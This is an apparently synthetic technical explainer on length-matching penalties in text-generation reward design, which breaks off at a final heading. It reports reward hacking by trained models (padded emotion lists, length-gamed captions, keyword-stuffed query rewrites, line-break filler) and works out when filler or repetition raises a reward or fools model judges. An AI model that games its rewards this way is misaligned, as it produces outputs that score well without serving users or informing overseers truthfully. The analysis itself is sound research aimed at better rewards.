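# Length-matching penalties in text rewards and the exploits they leave open

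## What is a length-matching penalty, and what is it meant to fix?

A length-matching penalty is a part of a training reward that lowers a generated text's score as its length moves away from a target in either direction. Developers add it to scores that give partial credit, because a model can often raise such a score by stopping early or writing too much. *BERT as a Teacher* (Schmidt and Hofmann, 2020) already described penalizing differences from a reference text's length as common when a model writes in response to a given input.

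In page transcription, a model receives the image of a page and writes out its text, and a program compares the result with a transcription known to be correct, the reference. Rangapur, Jimeno Yepes and colleagues (2026) describe such a model, with 4 billion parameters, in *OCRia-1 Technical Report*. They trained it first on about 101,000 pages paired with their transcriptions, and then on 11,234 pages by reinforcement learning. In that second stage, the model transcribes the same page several times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more probable. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, meaning a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt.

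The score in this system is a partial-credit metric, because most of its thirty-four terms give credit for whatever is right in an imperfect output. Under an all-or-nothing test, a nearly correct table and a missing table would both score zero, so the model would get no signal that one is closer. But the score that training optimises is a proxy reward, a stand-in for the faithful page the developers want. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people use it as a target. Reinforcement learning makes the score a target, so any habit that raises it becomes more probable, whether or not it improves the transcription.

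### How word overlap rewards the wrong length

Most partial-credit metrics for text build on two fractions. Suppose the output has $n$ words, the reference has $n^*$ words, and $m$ words match. Precision is $m/n$, the share of the output's words that match. Recall is $m/n^*$, the share of the reference's words that the output contains. F1 is their harmonic mean, which simplifies to $2m/(n+n^*)$. A word normally counts as matched only as often as it occurs in the reference, so writing "the" fifty times earns little.

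Take a reference of 100 words and three outputs:

| Output | Words | Matches | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt at the whole page | 100 | 80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Only the large print at the top | 30 | 30 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| Everything, plus many alternative guesses | 300 | 95 | 0.32 | 0.95 | 0.48 |

Precision ranks the stub first, which is why BLEU, an old precision-based score for translation, has a separate brevity penalty. Recall ranks the bloated output first, which is a problem in practice. Rangapur and colleagues note that the tests they use for bold, italics and other formatting measure only recall, so a model can raise its score by styling every line.

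F1 gets the ranking right here, but it isn't enough on its own, because it can reward truncation on a page that is partly hard and padding on a page that is hard throughout. Adding one more word raises the expected F1 exactly when the chance of a match is greater than half the current F1. Suppose the first 50 words of a page are clear and the last 50 are in tiny print that the model reads correctly 30% of the time. Stopping after the clear half gives an F1 of 0.67, while continuing to the end gives about 0.65, even though it adds fifteen correct words. A weak model can instead raise its score by padding. If it has written 100 words for a 100-word page and 40 of them match, its F1 is 0.40, and another 100 guesses that match a quarter of the time raise it to 0.43.

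Scores that a neural network has learned from human judgements have a similar problem. In *Aligning Audio Captions with Human Preferences*, Hegde, Mahfuz and colleagues (2025) trained a model to describe sounds in words, using a reward model fitted to people's choices between captions. In their first experiments, the model gamed the reward mainly through length. Length can also drift in either direction within one project. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) reports that answers shrank towards nothing under plain outcome-based training, but grew without limit under a richer reward after the researchers removed its length penalty.

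Length is appealing to correct because a program can count it without understanding the text. A complete and faithful transcription is about as long as the reference, so a large difference in length is a sign that something went wrong. But a text can have the right length and still be worthless, which causes most of the problems with these penalties.

### The main formulas

Write $L$ for the output's length and $L^*$ for the target. The simplest version subtracts a charge in proportion to the gap:

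$$R = \text{content score} - \alpha\,|L - L^*|$$

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025) used this additive penalty in *L1* to train a model that reasons step by step in text before answering mathematics problems. The content score is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$ is 0.0003 per token (a token is a word or a piece of one). Plotted against output length, the length term peaks at the target and falls in a straight line on either side. The penalty depends on how many tokens the output is off by, not on the proportion, so an output twice as long as a 100-token target loses 0.03, while one twice as long as a 2,000-token target loses 0.6. A miss of about 3,300 tokens cancels the reward for a correct answer. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes a cruder penalty that subtracts $\alpha L$ and has no target, so the shortest of several equally good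 outputs always scores highest.

The exponential form works with proportions instead:

$$R_{\text{len}} = \exp\left(-\frac{|L - L^*|}{L^*}\right)$$

*Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) adds this term, with a weight, to a content score, which is an F1 computed over topics rather than words. In the paper's early trials, summaries had run to as much as five times the target length, at which the formula gives 0.02. The term can penalize long outputs more heavily than short ones, because an output can be several hundred per cent too long but never more than 100% too short. On the short side, the term never falls below 0.37, even for an empty summary.

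A length gate multiplies the content score by a factor between 0 and 1. In the transcription system of Rangapur and colleagues, the factor stays at 1 until the output is about 1.5 times as long as the reference, then falls linearly to 0 at about four times. For shorter outputs, it stays at 1 down to about 0.6 times the reference length, falls to 0.3 at about 0.2 times, and stays at 0.3 below that. An allowance of 250 characters keeps short pages from losing credit over trivial differences, and a further factor reduces credit in proportion to runaway repetition. Because the gate multiplies, it can only take away credit that the content has earned, whereas an added term raises or lowers the reward by the same amount whatever the content is.

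A one-sided penalty applies only to text that is too long or only to text that is too short. The same transcription system has one for overlong output. It is zero until the text exceeds the reference by 30% or 250 characters, whichever is more, and then rises linearly to 1. Only the gate applies to short outputs because, according to the developers, a penalty on short text can leave an empty output with a higher reward than half a page. Presumably this happens when both get the maximum penalty, since half a page can also lose points for errors that a blank cannot contain.

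The slope of a one-sided penalty matters. Hegde and colleagues subtract $\alpha\,(1 - L^*/L)(L - L^*)$ from the reward when a caption's length $L$ exceeds an expected length $L^*$ of 13. With their $\alpha$ of 0.4 for public data, a caption of length 14 loses 0.03 and one of length 26 loses 2.6, on a reward that otherwise runs from 0 to 1. *HunyuanOCR-1.5* (2026), which describes another transcription model, uses the most abrupt variant, giving zero reward to any output that passes a token limit or ends in a repeating fragment.

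A tolerance band leaves a range of lengths unpenalized. *LongWriter-Zero* (2025), a paper on very long essays, sets the length reward to 1 anywhere between a lower and an upper bound. Below the lower bound, the reward is the output's length divided by that bound. Above the upper bound, it falls linearly, reaching zero at a set maximum length.

The table compares the five forms. The additive row assumes a target of 1,000 tokens, and the gate and the one-sided penalty assume a page of 3,000 characters. The band is invented and runs from 900 to 1,100 words, with a maximum of 2,200.

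| Form | How it enters the reward | Half the target | At the target | Double the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive (Aggarwal and Welleck) | subtracted | 0.15 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Exponential (Li and colleagues) | added, with a weight | 0.61 | 1 | 0.37 |
| Length gate (Rangapur and colleagues) | multiplies content scores | 0.97 | 1 | 0.84 |
| One-sided (Rangapur and colleagues) | subtracted, with a weight | 0 | 0 | 0.70 |
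| Tolerance band (*LongWriter-Zero*) | averaged with other terms | 0.56 | 1 | 0.18 |

The gate is lenient. An output that stops at half a page keeps 97% of the credit its content has earned, so nearly all the incentive to keep writing has to come from the content scores.

### What the target length stands for

These formulas look interchangeable, but the number in the place of $L^*$ can mean quite different things.

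In transcription, the target length is the length of a reference answer. If the reference has 3,000 characters, an output of about that length is evidence that the model transcribed the whole page. The model does not see the target, so it has to read the page to produce the right length. Li and colleagues instead set one expected length from a small validation set. That target is a typical length, so it may be wrong for a particular group of documents.

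Sometimes the user's prompt specifies a length, so meeting it is part of the task. In *Prompt-Based Length Controlled Generation with Reinforcement Learning*, Jie, Meng and colleagues (2023) trained summarisers to obey requests for more than, fewer than, exactly, or between given numbers of tokens. For "more than" and "fewer than", the reward penalises only lengths on the wrong side of the limit. For "exactly", it penalises the absolute difference from the target, and for "between", it penalises lengths outside the range. The reward in their rule-based version measures only length, and they rely on a separate term, which trains the model on human-written summaries, to preserve quality.

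A computing budget is different again, because using less than the full budget is not a fault. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) caps mathematical reasoning at 20,480 tokens. Its penalty is zero up to 16,384 tokens, then falls linearly to −1 at the cap, and doesn't depend on the length of a reference answer. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) extends the formula to any budget and any type of resource by measuring how much an agent uses relative to its budget. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) replaces the penalty with a bonus only for correct answers shorter than the target.

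A two-sided penalty is a poor fit for a token budget. Aggarwal and Welleck's prompts ask the model to "Think for" a given number of tokens, as a user might, but the number is meant to ration computation. Their exact-length model uses as many tokens on easy problems as on hard ones, so they trained a second version with a maximum instead of an exact target. In that version, a correct answer gets a higher reward the further it stays below the limit, up to a ceiling.

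### Group-relative training

Many of the systems above use group-relative training, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each prompt the policy produces a group of outputs (64 in that work), and each output $i$ receives an advantage, the number that decides how strongly training raises or lowers its probability:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{s_R}$$

Here $R_i$ is the output's reward, $\bar{R}$ is the group's average reward and $s_R$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Only differences within the group count, and dividing by the standard deviation stretches small differences to a standard size. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) shows that this gives extra weight to prompts on which the rewards barely vary. It also finds a length bias in the original objective, which divides each output's contribution by its own length, so that a long wrong answer is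 penalized less per token than a short one. The paper removes both divisions. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), dropping the standard deviation has the drawback of giving less weight to prompts with only a few correct answers among many failures. Suppose four correct answers miss their target length by 0, 100, 200 and 300 tokens. With the additive penalty of Aggarwal and Welleck, they earn 1.00, 0.97, 0.94 and 0.91, and their advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. When content scores tie, as they do here, length alone determines the advantages. Making $\alpha$ ten times smaller leaves them unchanged, because the standard deviation shrinks by the same factor. The weight on length matters only in groups where the content scores differ.

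## How well do length penalties stop truncation and over-generation?

Length penalties can stop a model from padding its output, and in one direct comparison they did so with almost no loss in score. There is much less evidence on truncation, because the researchers who describe these problems in most detail were dealing with outputs that were too long.

### Free synonyms in emotion recognition

In *AffectGPT-RL*, Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to list, in any words, the emotions that one person shows in a short video. They built it on a 7-billion-parameter language model and first trained it on about 31,000 labelled clips. They then used GRPO on 1,000 clips that experts had labelled by hand, and tested it on 532 others.

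Free word choice makes scoring awkward because "joyful" should count as correct when the reference is "happy". The metric therefore groups words before counting matches. It reduces each word to a base form and replaces synonyms with a single word. Then it maps each emotion to its broad category using an emotion wheel, a chart that places specific emotions under broader ones. The score is an F1 over the distinct groups, averaged over five wheels.

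The merging left a loophole. If the metric treats "angry, furious, irate, mad" as one prediction, the last three words don't lower precision. A word from a new group lowers precision if it is wrong, but it might also match. By the rule for F1 in the previous section, adding such a word raises expected F1 whenever its chance of matching is more than half the current F1, which is about one in three at this model's scores. The trained model did produce long lists full of redundant emotion words, which took longer to generate and were harder to read.

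Lian and colleagues tried three penalties. Each multiplies the score by a factor that depends on the number of emotion words in the output, $|o|$, and in the reference, $|y|$. The factor is 1 if the output has no more words than the reference. Otherwise it is one of these:

$$P_1=\frac{1}{|o|-|y|+1},\qquad P_2=\frac{|y|}{|o|},\qquad P_3=\frac{\log|y|}{\log|o|}$$

These are length gates that act only on long outputs. For a reference of four words, they work out as follows:

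| Words in the output | $P_1$ | $P_2$ | $P_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| 8 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Under all three penalties, adding a synonym after the fourth word now lowers the reward, because it leaves F1 unchanged and shrinks the factor. Lian and colleagues describe $P_3$ as the loosest, which is true for references of three or more words. For a one-word reference it is the harshest, because the logarithm of 1 is zero, so the formula as written gives a two-word list no reward.

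They then trained the model with each penalty and without any:

| Penalty | Score, single run | Mean of three runs | Overlong lists? | Reward degradation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.39 | – | yes | no |
| $P_3$ | 68.05 | 68.00 ± 0.10 | no | no |
| $P_2$ | 67.79 | 68.05 ± 0.33 | no | no |
| $P_1$ | 67.60 | 67.74 ± 0.15 | no | yes |

The score was 62.52 before reinforcement learning. Training raised it by 5.87 points without a penalty and by 5.53 with $P_3$. This difference may be noise, because repeated runs with $P_2$ varied by about as much, and the ranking of $P_2$ and $P_3$ reverses when scores are averaged over three runs.

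Lian and colleagues recommend $P_2$ or $P_3$ because $P_1$ led to "reward degradation". They don't define the term, but it presumably means that the reward got worse during training. One plausible cause is that a strict penalty can lower the reward even when the model adds a correct word. Suppose the reference has four distinct emotions and the model lists four, three of them correct, for an F1 of 0.75. Adding the missing emotion as a fifth word raises F1 to 0.89, but the reward falls to 0.44 under $P_1$ and 0.71 under $P_2$. It rises only under $P_3$, slightly, to 0.77. Replacing the wrong word would avoid the penalty, but the model can't identify which word is wrong.

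The main weakness of this experiment is that Lian and colleagues mark each version only as overlong or not, without a word count. We therefore know that they no longer judged the lists overlong, but not how much the lists shrank.

The project's history also suggests how easily this exploit can go unreported. The first version of *AffectGPT-R1* (Lian, 2025) reported a gain from 62.52 to 66.35 and mentioned neither long lists nor a length penalty. A later revision added both. Padding would have raised the original score, so nobody could tell from that score whether the first model was padding its answers.

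### Did the outputs get better?

The scores in the emotion experiment come from the same metric that training rewarded, and that metric doesn't penalise synonyms. The unpenalised model would probably have scored highest even if its answers were no better. The 0.34 points that $P_3$ gave up may have been undeserved credit for padding, which is somewhat in the penalties' favour. But it also means nobody has shown that the shorter lists better describe the people in the videos. A direct test would have had people compare lists from the penalised and unpenalised models.

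The closest thing to an outside check is a broader benchmark of nine datasets, where the average score rose to 79.48, from 74.77 for the earlier model without reinforcement learning. The gains came from tasks that involve naming emotions, while scores fell by between 0.2 and 1.9 points on the four datasets where the task is only to classify a speaker's sentiment as positive or negative. Lian and colleagues attribute this drop partly to the model listing nuanced emotion words when a single label would be enough.

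The model in that comparison seems to be the one trained with $P_3$, since both score 68.05 on the open-vocabulary test. If so, it was still over-generating after the penalty had supposedly fixed the problem. My guess is that it learned to match the length of the training references and kept generating text of that length on a task that needs fewer words.

 Nothing in the reward taught it to be brief in general.

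Hegde and colleagues' audio captioner had gamed its reward mainly through length. They had four annotators compare 250 pairs of captions, each with one caption from the original model and one from the version trained with the length penalty. The "hard" clips are those on which earlier captions had failed or scored worst. The table shows how often the model trained with the penalty won, first according to the reward model and then according to the annotators.

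| Test clips | Win rate, reward model | Win rate, people |
|---|---|---|
| Public, ordinary | 51.8% | 48.0% |
| Public, hard | 59.1% | 53.9% |
| Proprietary, ordinary | 64.5% | 53.4% |
| Proprietary, hard | 69.9% | 59.1% |

The reward model was more favourable than the annotators on every set, by 4 to 11 points. Some gap is normal after training optimises a score, but this one remained with the length penalty in force, so length can't have been the only problem with the reward. When Hegde and colleagues roughly doubled the number of human comparisons used to train the reward model, the human win rate on the ordinary public clips rose from 43.6% to 48.0%.

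These results show little about the penalty's effect, because the comparison doesn't include a model trained without it. Hegde and colleagues also give no average caption lengths. One of the two sample captions they print for the trained model has 13 words, which is where the penalty begins if it counts words. The original model's caption for that clip has 9, and the human captions have between 5 and 10. A single caption is weak evidence, but a one-sided penalty does not penalize any length up to the limit.

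### When a long answer isn't padding

Medical questions are a harder case for a length penalty, because a doctor may want several possible answers. Taveekitworachai, Pongjirapat and colleagues (2025), in *Single Answer Is Not Enough*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer with a ranked list. One of their rewards gives full credit if the reference answer appears anywhere in the list. Another gives $1/r$, where $r$ is the position of the first correct item, so a correct answer in third place earns a third of the credit. Neither reward penalizes items after the correct one, so adding items to the end of the list can raise the reward but never lower it.

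Taveekitworachai and colleagues point out this risk and discuss a length-penalised variant. Their runs without a penalty suggest what the penalty has to counter. For the table, a language model judged whether each list contained a correct answer, and the ranking score is the average of $1/r$, as a percentage.

| Training reward | Average items | Lists with a correct answer | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|
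| None (original model) | 2.4 | 40.0% | 33.1 |
| Correct answer anywhere | 5.9 | 56.6% | 40.3 |
| $1/r$, matching by wording | 17.0 | 61.6% | 44.9 |
| $1/r$, matching by meaning | 4.5 | 60.9% | 48.7 |

The last two rows differ in how items are matched to the reference for the reward. With matching by wording, the model listed 17 items on average. When a language model judged whether an item meant the same as the reference, the lists were about a quarter as long, contained a correct answer almost as often, and ranked it higher. A better content score therefore removed most of the excess without a length penalty, perhaps because the model no longer had to list one diagnosis under several names.

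Excess length doesn't always come from gaming the reward. Four other starting models averaged more than 700 items after training with the list rewards. Taveekitworachai and colleagues suspect that these models were repeating themselves at the end of the list and had become less likely to stop. They saw something similar in a model trained only to imitate worked answers to multiple-choice questions, which had no reward to exploit. When asked for a list, it soon began repeating itself and averaged 142 items. A length penalty could discourage both reward gaming and this kind of repetition, but a drop in length wouldn't show which one it had fixed.

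The same study shows how a separate measure of quality can help. In a version that asked for one short answer, the reward checked only whether the response contained the reference wording, and the model learned to give several answers where one was requested. This earned more reward in training, but the judges were told to mark such answers down, and the accuracy they measured fell from 43.2% before training to 25.2% after it. When this model was then asked for lists, it often put several answers into a single item, which a penalty on the number of items would miss.

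Choosing a target length for a list is also difficult, because the reference contains only one answer. Taveekitworachai and colleagues rescored one model's lists on 1,149 questions for which experts had approved additional answers. Under the original scoring, 233 lists were correct, and another 43 counted as wrong but contained an answer that the experts accepted. A penalty that pulled every list towards one item would remove some of these valid alternatives along with the padding.

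### The missing evidence on truncation

Neither the emotion penalties nor the audio penalty acts on short outputs. In the emotion task, a model that names one emotion when the reference has four keeps a penalty factor of 1, and only the loss of recall counts against stopping there. Li and colleagues' exponential term penalizes outputs that are too short as well as too long, but the problem they reported was overlong summaries.

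To test properly whether a length penalty prevents truncation, researchers would train the same model with and without the penalty on a task where stopping early raises the content score. They would then count how many outputs stop early in each case and have people judge whether the longer ones are more complete. They would also need to check whether features other than length had changed.

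## What can text of exactly the right length still earn?

Text of exactly the target length can earn whatever the content score gives it, because the length term is the same for good text and filler. A strong enough penalty on short outputs can also backfire, because a model that would otherwise stop halfway can raise its reward by filling the remaining length with useless words.

Write the reward for an output $y$ as $R(y) = S(y) + g(L)$, where $S$ is the content score and $g$ depends only on the length $L$. For two outputs of the same length, $g$ cancels:

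$$R(y_1) - R(y_2) = S(y_1) - S(y_2)$$

If the length term multiplies the content score instead, the difference is $g(L)\,[S(y_1)-S(y_2)]$. The ranking still depends on $S$ alone, so every flaw in the content score remains at the target length. In group-relative training, when all outputs in a group have the same length, subtracting the group mean also removes an added length term, and dividing by the standard deviation removes a multiplied one. The policy then learns exactly what it would have learned without the penalty.

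A length term affects the ranking only when outputs differ in length, and sometimes it ranks them the wrong way round.

### Half an answer and fifty words of filler

In an invented example, the reference has 100 words, and an answer gives the first 50 correctly and then stops. Its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.5, so its F1 is 0.667. Adding 50 words of filler that match nothing in the reference lowers F1 to $2 \times 50/(100+100) = 0.5$, so plain F1 discourages filler.

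Next, we multiply F1 by $\exp(-|L-L^*|/L^*)$, the exponential formula that Li and colleagues add to their reward. The short answer is 50% under the target length, so its factor is 0.607 and its reward is 0.404. The padded answer has a factor of 1, so its reward stays at 0.5. The penalty reverses the ranking, and padding now raises the reward by about a quarter.

The gain begins with the first useless word. With $k$ words of filler, the reward is

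$$\frac{100}{150+k}\; e^{-(50-k)/100}$$

Each extra word lowers the F1 by at most 0.67% but raises the length factor by 1%, so the reward rises steadily until the answer reaches 100 words. In reinforcement learning, the policy therefore doesn't have to find a fully padded answer by chance, because slightly padded answers already score higher than unpadded ones. With this factor, padding up to the target length raises the reward for any correct answer that stops early, not just for half an answer.

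The penalty also does what its designers want. On the earlier page that ended in tiny print, stopping halfway scored slightly higher than continuing under plain F1. With the length factor, continuing earns 0.65 and stopping earns 0.404, so the reward now encourages a model to continue if it can make a decent attempt. But filler earns 0.5, which also beats stopping, so the reward encourages a model to write something even when it can't read the tiny print at all. At a fixed length, a wrong guess scores no lower than filler. In transcription, invented text may well be worse than a gap, because readers are more likely to notice a gap.

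The table lists two other ways of using length, each with a weight of 0.5. One subtracts the proportional gap $|L-L^*|/L^*$, and the other adds the exponential term as a bonus.

| Output | Words | F1 alone | Times length factor | Minus length penalty | Plus length bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete and correct | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| Correct half, honest attempt at the rest | 100 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 1.15 |
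| Correct half, then filler | 100 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Correct half, then stop | 50 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.97 |
| Only filler | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Blank | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.50 | 0.18 |

### Subtracting, adding or multiplying

With a subtracted penalty, the weight decides whether filler pays. If the weight is $\beta$, the short answer earns $0.667 - 0.5\beta$ and the padded one earns 0.5. Padding therefore pays when $\beta$ is greater than one third. More generally, if an answer correctly gives a share $f$ of the reference and then stops, padding it to full length pays when

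$$\beta > \frac{f}{1+f}$$

The less complete an answer is, the lower the penalty weight at which padding becomes worthwhile. This threshold is 0.47 for an answer that is 90% complete and 0.09 for one that is 10% complete. At a weight of 0.5 or more, padding is worthwhile for every incomplete answer.

One difference from the multiplied version might matter in training. F1 drops fastest with the first few words of filler, so adding the first word to the half answer raises the reward only when $\beta$ is above 0.44. When $\beta$ is between 0.33 and 0.44, a little filler lowers the reward but filling the whole gap raises it. A policy that explores by small changes could miss the exploit in that range.

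The threshold also depends on how much the filler lowers the content score. Aggarwal and Welleck's content score checks only the final answer, so filler that leaves the answer intact doesn't lower it, and any positive penalty weight is enough to reward padding up to the target length. Their penalty of 0.0003 per token is small compared with the numbers above. It comes to 0.015 on a 50-token gap, while filler lowers F1 by 0.167 in the example. Even so, a correct solution that is 500 tokens under its target gains 0.15 by adding 500 tokens of any text that leaves the answer intact.

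A one-sided penalty on long outputs avoids this problem. Neither answer in the example exceeds 100 words, so they keep their F1 scores of 0.667 and 0.5 and the model has no reason to pad. It also has no new reason to finish the page. *CoRe* (2026), which describes a model that rewrites search queries for a video service, uses a one-sided factor of this kind:

$$\min\left(\frac{L_{\text{target}}}{L},\,1\right)^{\lambda}$$

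The policy had learned to append clauses naming several things the user might have meant, because the relevance model gave slightly higher scores to rewrites with more keywords. The length factor lowers the reward for rewrites longer than the target but is always 1 up to that length, so the policy could still use any spare words for extra keywords.

A flat stretch in the gate changes how much filler raises the reward. Rangapur and colleagues' gate stays at 1 down to about 60% of the reference length. Suppose it multiplied F1 on a page long enough for their 250-character allowance not to matter. A model that output only a correct half of the page would score about 0.55. Adding ten words of filler per hundred words of reference would raise that to 0.63, but adding fifty would lower it to 0.50. Padding would therefore help only until the output reached about 60% of the reference length. Their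 actual content scores are not a simple F1, and their separate repetition factor would catch the crudest filler, so this example shows only the effect of the gate's shape.

A length bonus added to the correctness reward has a worse weakness, because it rewards filler with no correct content. In the table, 100 useless words earn 0.5 this way. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) tested a reward of this type for mathematics, $R = L/L_{\max} + R_{\text{correctness}}$. It uses a maximum length instead of a reference length, and an output that reaches the maximum gets the whole bonus whether or not it solves the problem. Many outputs hit the limit before they reached a conclusion, which severely hurt accuracy. *Chart-RVR* (2025) reports that in another system with a length reward, the policy sometimes filled the extra space with line breaks.

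When the content score is multiplied by the length penalty, pure filler earns nothing, provided its content score is exactly zero. Under the emotion penalties that Lian and colleagues tried, for example, a list with no matching emotion earns zero however many words it contains. But longer texts rarely have a content score of exactly zero.

### How low does an overlap score go?

Any two pieces of English prose share words such as "the", "of" and "is". If 15 of 100 off-topic words match the reference by chance, the F1 is 0.15, and the exponential factor doesn't reduce it because the text is at the target length. Ten correct words with nothing after them have an F1 of 0.18, but the factor cuts it to 0.07, about half the off-topic text's score.

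An older study, *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (Krishna, Roy and Iyyer, 2021), shows how high this floor can be on real text. It examined a benchmark of paragraph-length answers to questions from a Reddit forum. The benchmark's main metric was ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. The benchmark compared each output with about 12 human answers on average and kept the best score.

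They tried two baselines that make no attempt to answer. One copies the question five times in a row, and the other picks a random answer to some other question in the training data. These are the scores on the validation questions:

| Output | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| Random answer to another question | 16.2 |
| Question copied five times | 20.0 |
| RAG, an existing system that looks up documents first | 16.1 |
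| The researchers' own system, then top of the leaderboard | 24.4 |
| Longest human answer, scored against the other human answers | 21.2 |

An answer to the wrong question scored two thirds as high as the top system. The metric also ranked the top system above the human answers, although people comparing the two preferred the human answer 68% of the time and the system's 14%. The off-topic answer's score would be lower with a single reference, because the metric takes the best match among a dozen. Even so, multiplying a score like this by a length factor would leave off-topic text of the right length well above zero.

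*Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (Katzy, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared model-written code comments with strings of random tokens, each string exactly as long as the reference comment. The overlap metrics BLEU, ROUGE-L and METEOR gave most of the random strings scores close to zero. So the floor in the Reddit benchmark comes from ordinary language, which always contains some of the right words, and not from length alone.

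The newer kind of metric did worse in that test. BERTScore, for example, uses a neural network to turn each text into numerical vectors and measures how similar the vectors are. Random strings got scores that overlapped significantly with those of real comments on all the neural metrics that Katzy and colleagues tested this way. Multiplying by a length factor offers little protection if the content score doesn't reliably separate gibberish from an answer.

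### Repeating a fragment up to full length

Krishna and colleagues also ran an experiment close to the invented example. They took their system's answers, which averaged 187 tokens, kept only the first part of each, and repeated that part until it was as long as the original answer. The first two columns of scores below are theirs. The third is a calculation of what the fragment alone would earn if its score were multiplied by the exponential factor, with the original length as the target. The repeated version would keep its full score because it is already that length.

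| Share of answer kept | Fragment alone | Repeated to full length | Fragment alone, with length factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17.4 | 18.2 | 7.1 |
| 30% | 22.2 | 22.4 | 11.0 |
| 50% | 23.4 | 23.6 | 14.2 |
| 80% | 24.2 | 24.3 | 19.8 |
| 100% | 24.4 | 24.4 | 24.4 |

Text of the right length can still score well by repeating part of an answer. Half an answer, repeated once, earned 97% of the full score, and about 18 tokens repeated ten times earned 75%.

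The repetition itself, however, added only 0.2 points to the half answers and 0.8 to the shortest fragments. Nearly all of the score was there before any padding, so the experiment is mainly evidence that ROUGE-L is insensitive to missing content. It doesn't show that filler raises scores much. Krishna and colleagues conclude that longer outputs score higher but that simple repetition isn't enough to match a full answer.

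Padding carries little penalty when even the best outputs score low, which seems to be why it didn't lower the score here, though it did in the invented example. ROUGE-L roughly follows the same rule as F1, where an extra word raises the score if its chance of matching is more than half the current score. The answers here scored around 0.23, so a word needed only about a 12% chance of matching, and repeated everyday words seem to match at least that often.

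Without a length term, repeating half an answer added 0.2 points, which might be too small a gain to affect a training run. With the exponential factor, it would add 9.4. For the shortest fragments, the gain would rise from 0.8 points to 11.1. Nobody trained a model on this reward, so the calculation gives only the size of the incentive.

### Current metrics and model judges

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran the closest recent test in *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*. They deleted every other sentence of a text and had a language model fill the gaps using only what remained. They also replaced some texts with a response to a different task. The scorers included overlap metrics and four language models that judged each text against a reference. The table shows the change in average score, in standard deviations, on a set of long answers to questions.

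| Scorer | Half deleted, then refilled | Answer to another question |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | −0.24 | −1.18 |
| BLEU | −0.16 | −0.92 |
| BERTScore | +0.04 | −1.89 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.37 | −2.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.39 | −2.81 |
| GPT-5-mini | −0.17 | −3.10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.13 | −3.10 |

All seven scorers easily detected an answer to the wrong question, so purely off-topic text is a poor exploit against a model judge. They penalized an answer that had lost half its sentences far less. Some of this gap may be justified, because a capable model can often infer what a missing sentence said. The human ratings in the study cover only the unaltered texts, so we can't tell how much worse the refilled answers were.

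An earlier test on peer reviews of research papers produced a more worrying result. *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (2024) reports that deleting half the sentences lowered BLEU by 0.28 standard deviations and ROUGE-L by 0.07. After a model filled the gaps, BLEU returned to its original level and ROUGE-L rose to 0.09 above its original level. BLEU's brevity penalty probably explains part of its recovery. When the researchers instead appended empty sentences to complete reviews, BLEU fell by 0.17 and ROUGE-L by 0.20. So the overlap metrics penalised filler added to a complete review but not plausible text that replaced a missing half.

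Replacement text can score higher even when it contradicts the original. In one set of peer assessments, Xu and colleagues reversed each overall verdict while keeping the structure and vocabulary. BLEU rose by 0.63 standard deviations and ROUGE-L by 0.28. Scores from all four judges fell, though GPT-4o-mini's fell by only 0.26.

Model judges are also fairly good at ignoring filler added to a complete answer. In the same study, empty sentences significantly raised a judge's score in seven of twelve combinations of judge and peer-review dataset, but never on summaries or answers to questions. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) tested a small model with 7 billion parameters by pairing original answers with copies padded with repeated sentences. The model preferred the padded copy in 3 of 40 English comparisons (7.5%) and 10 of 40 Hindi ones (25%). Each language had only ten source answers, so the difference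 between languages may not mean much.

The most reassuring result comes from *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* (Walsh and Ivan, 2026), which rescored 545 short student answers to questions about handling difficult situations at work or in class. The scoring system uses GPT-5-series models to pick out relevant features and a regression to turn these into a score from 1 to 5.

| Added text | Average words | Average score |
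|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 3.11 |
| Restatement of the scenario | 96 | 3.12 |
| Stock sentence about being respectful and non-judgmental | 66 | 3.28 |
| Second copy of the whole answer | 107 | 2.82 |

Restating the scenario made answers 77% longer without changing the score, and copying the whole answer lowered it. This is an improvement on an older scoring system that Walsh and Ivan cite, which raised scores by 0.93 points on a six-point scale for the same kind of copying.

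A scorer that ignores filler without penalizing it isn't safe to combine with a two-sided length penalty. If restating the scenario doesn't lower the score, any reward for getting closer to a target length, however small, makes restating it worthwhile. Copying the answer is a smaller risk because it lowers the score by 0.29 points. It would still increase the total reward if the target were about 107 words and the penalty for writing only half as many were larger than 0.29.

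## Do trained models fill a length target with empty text?

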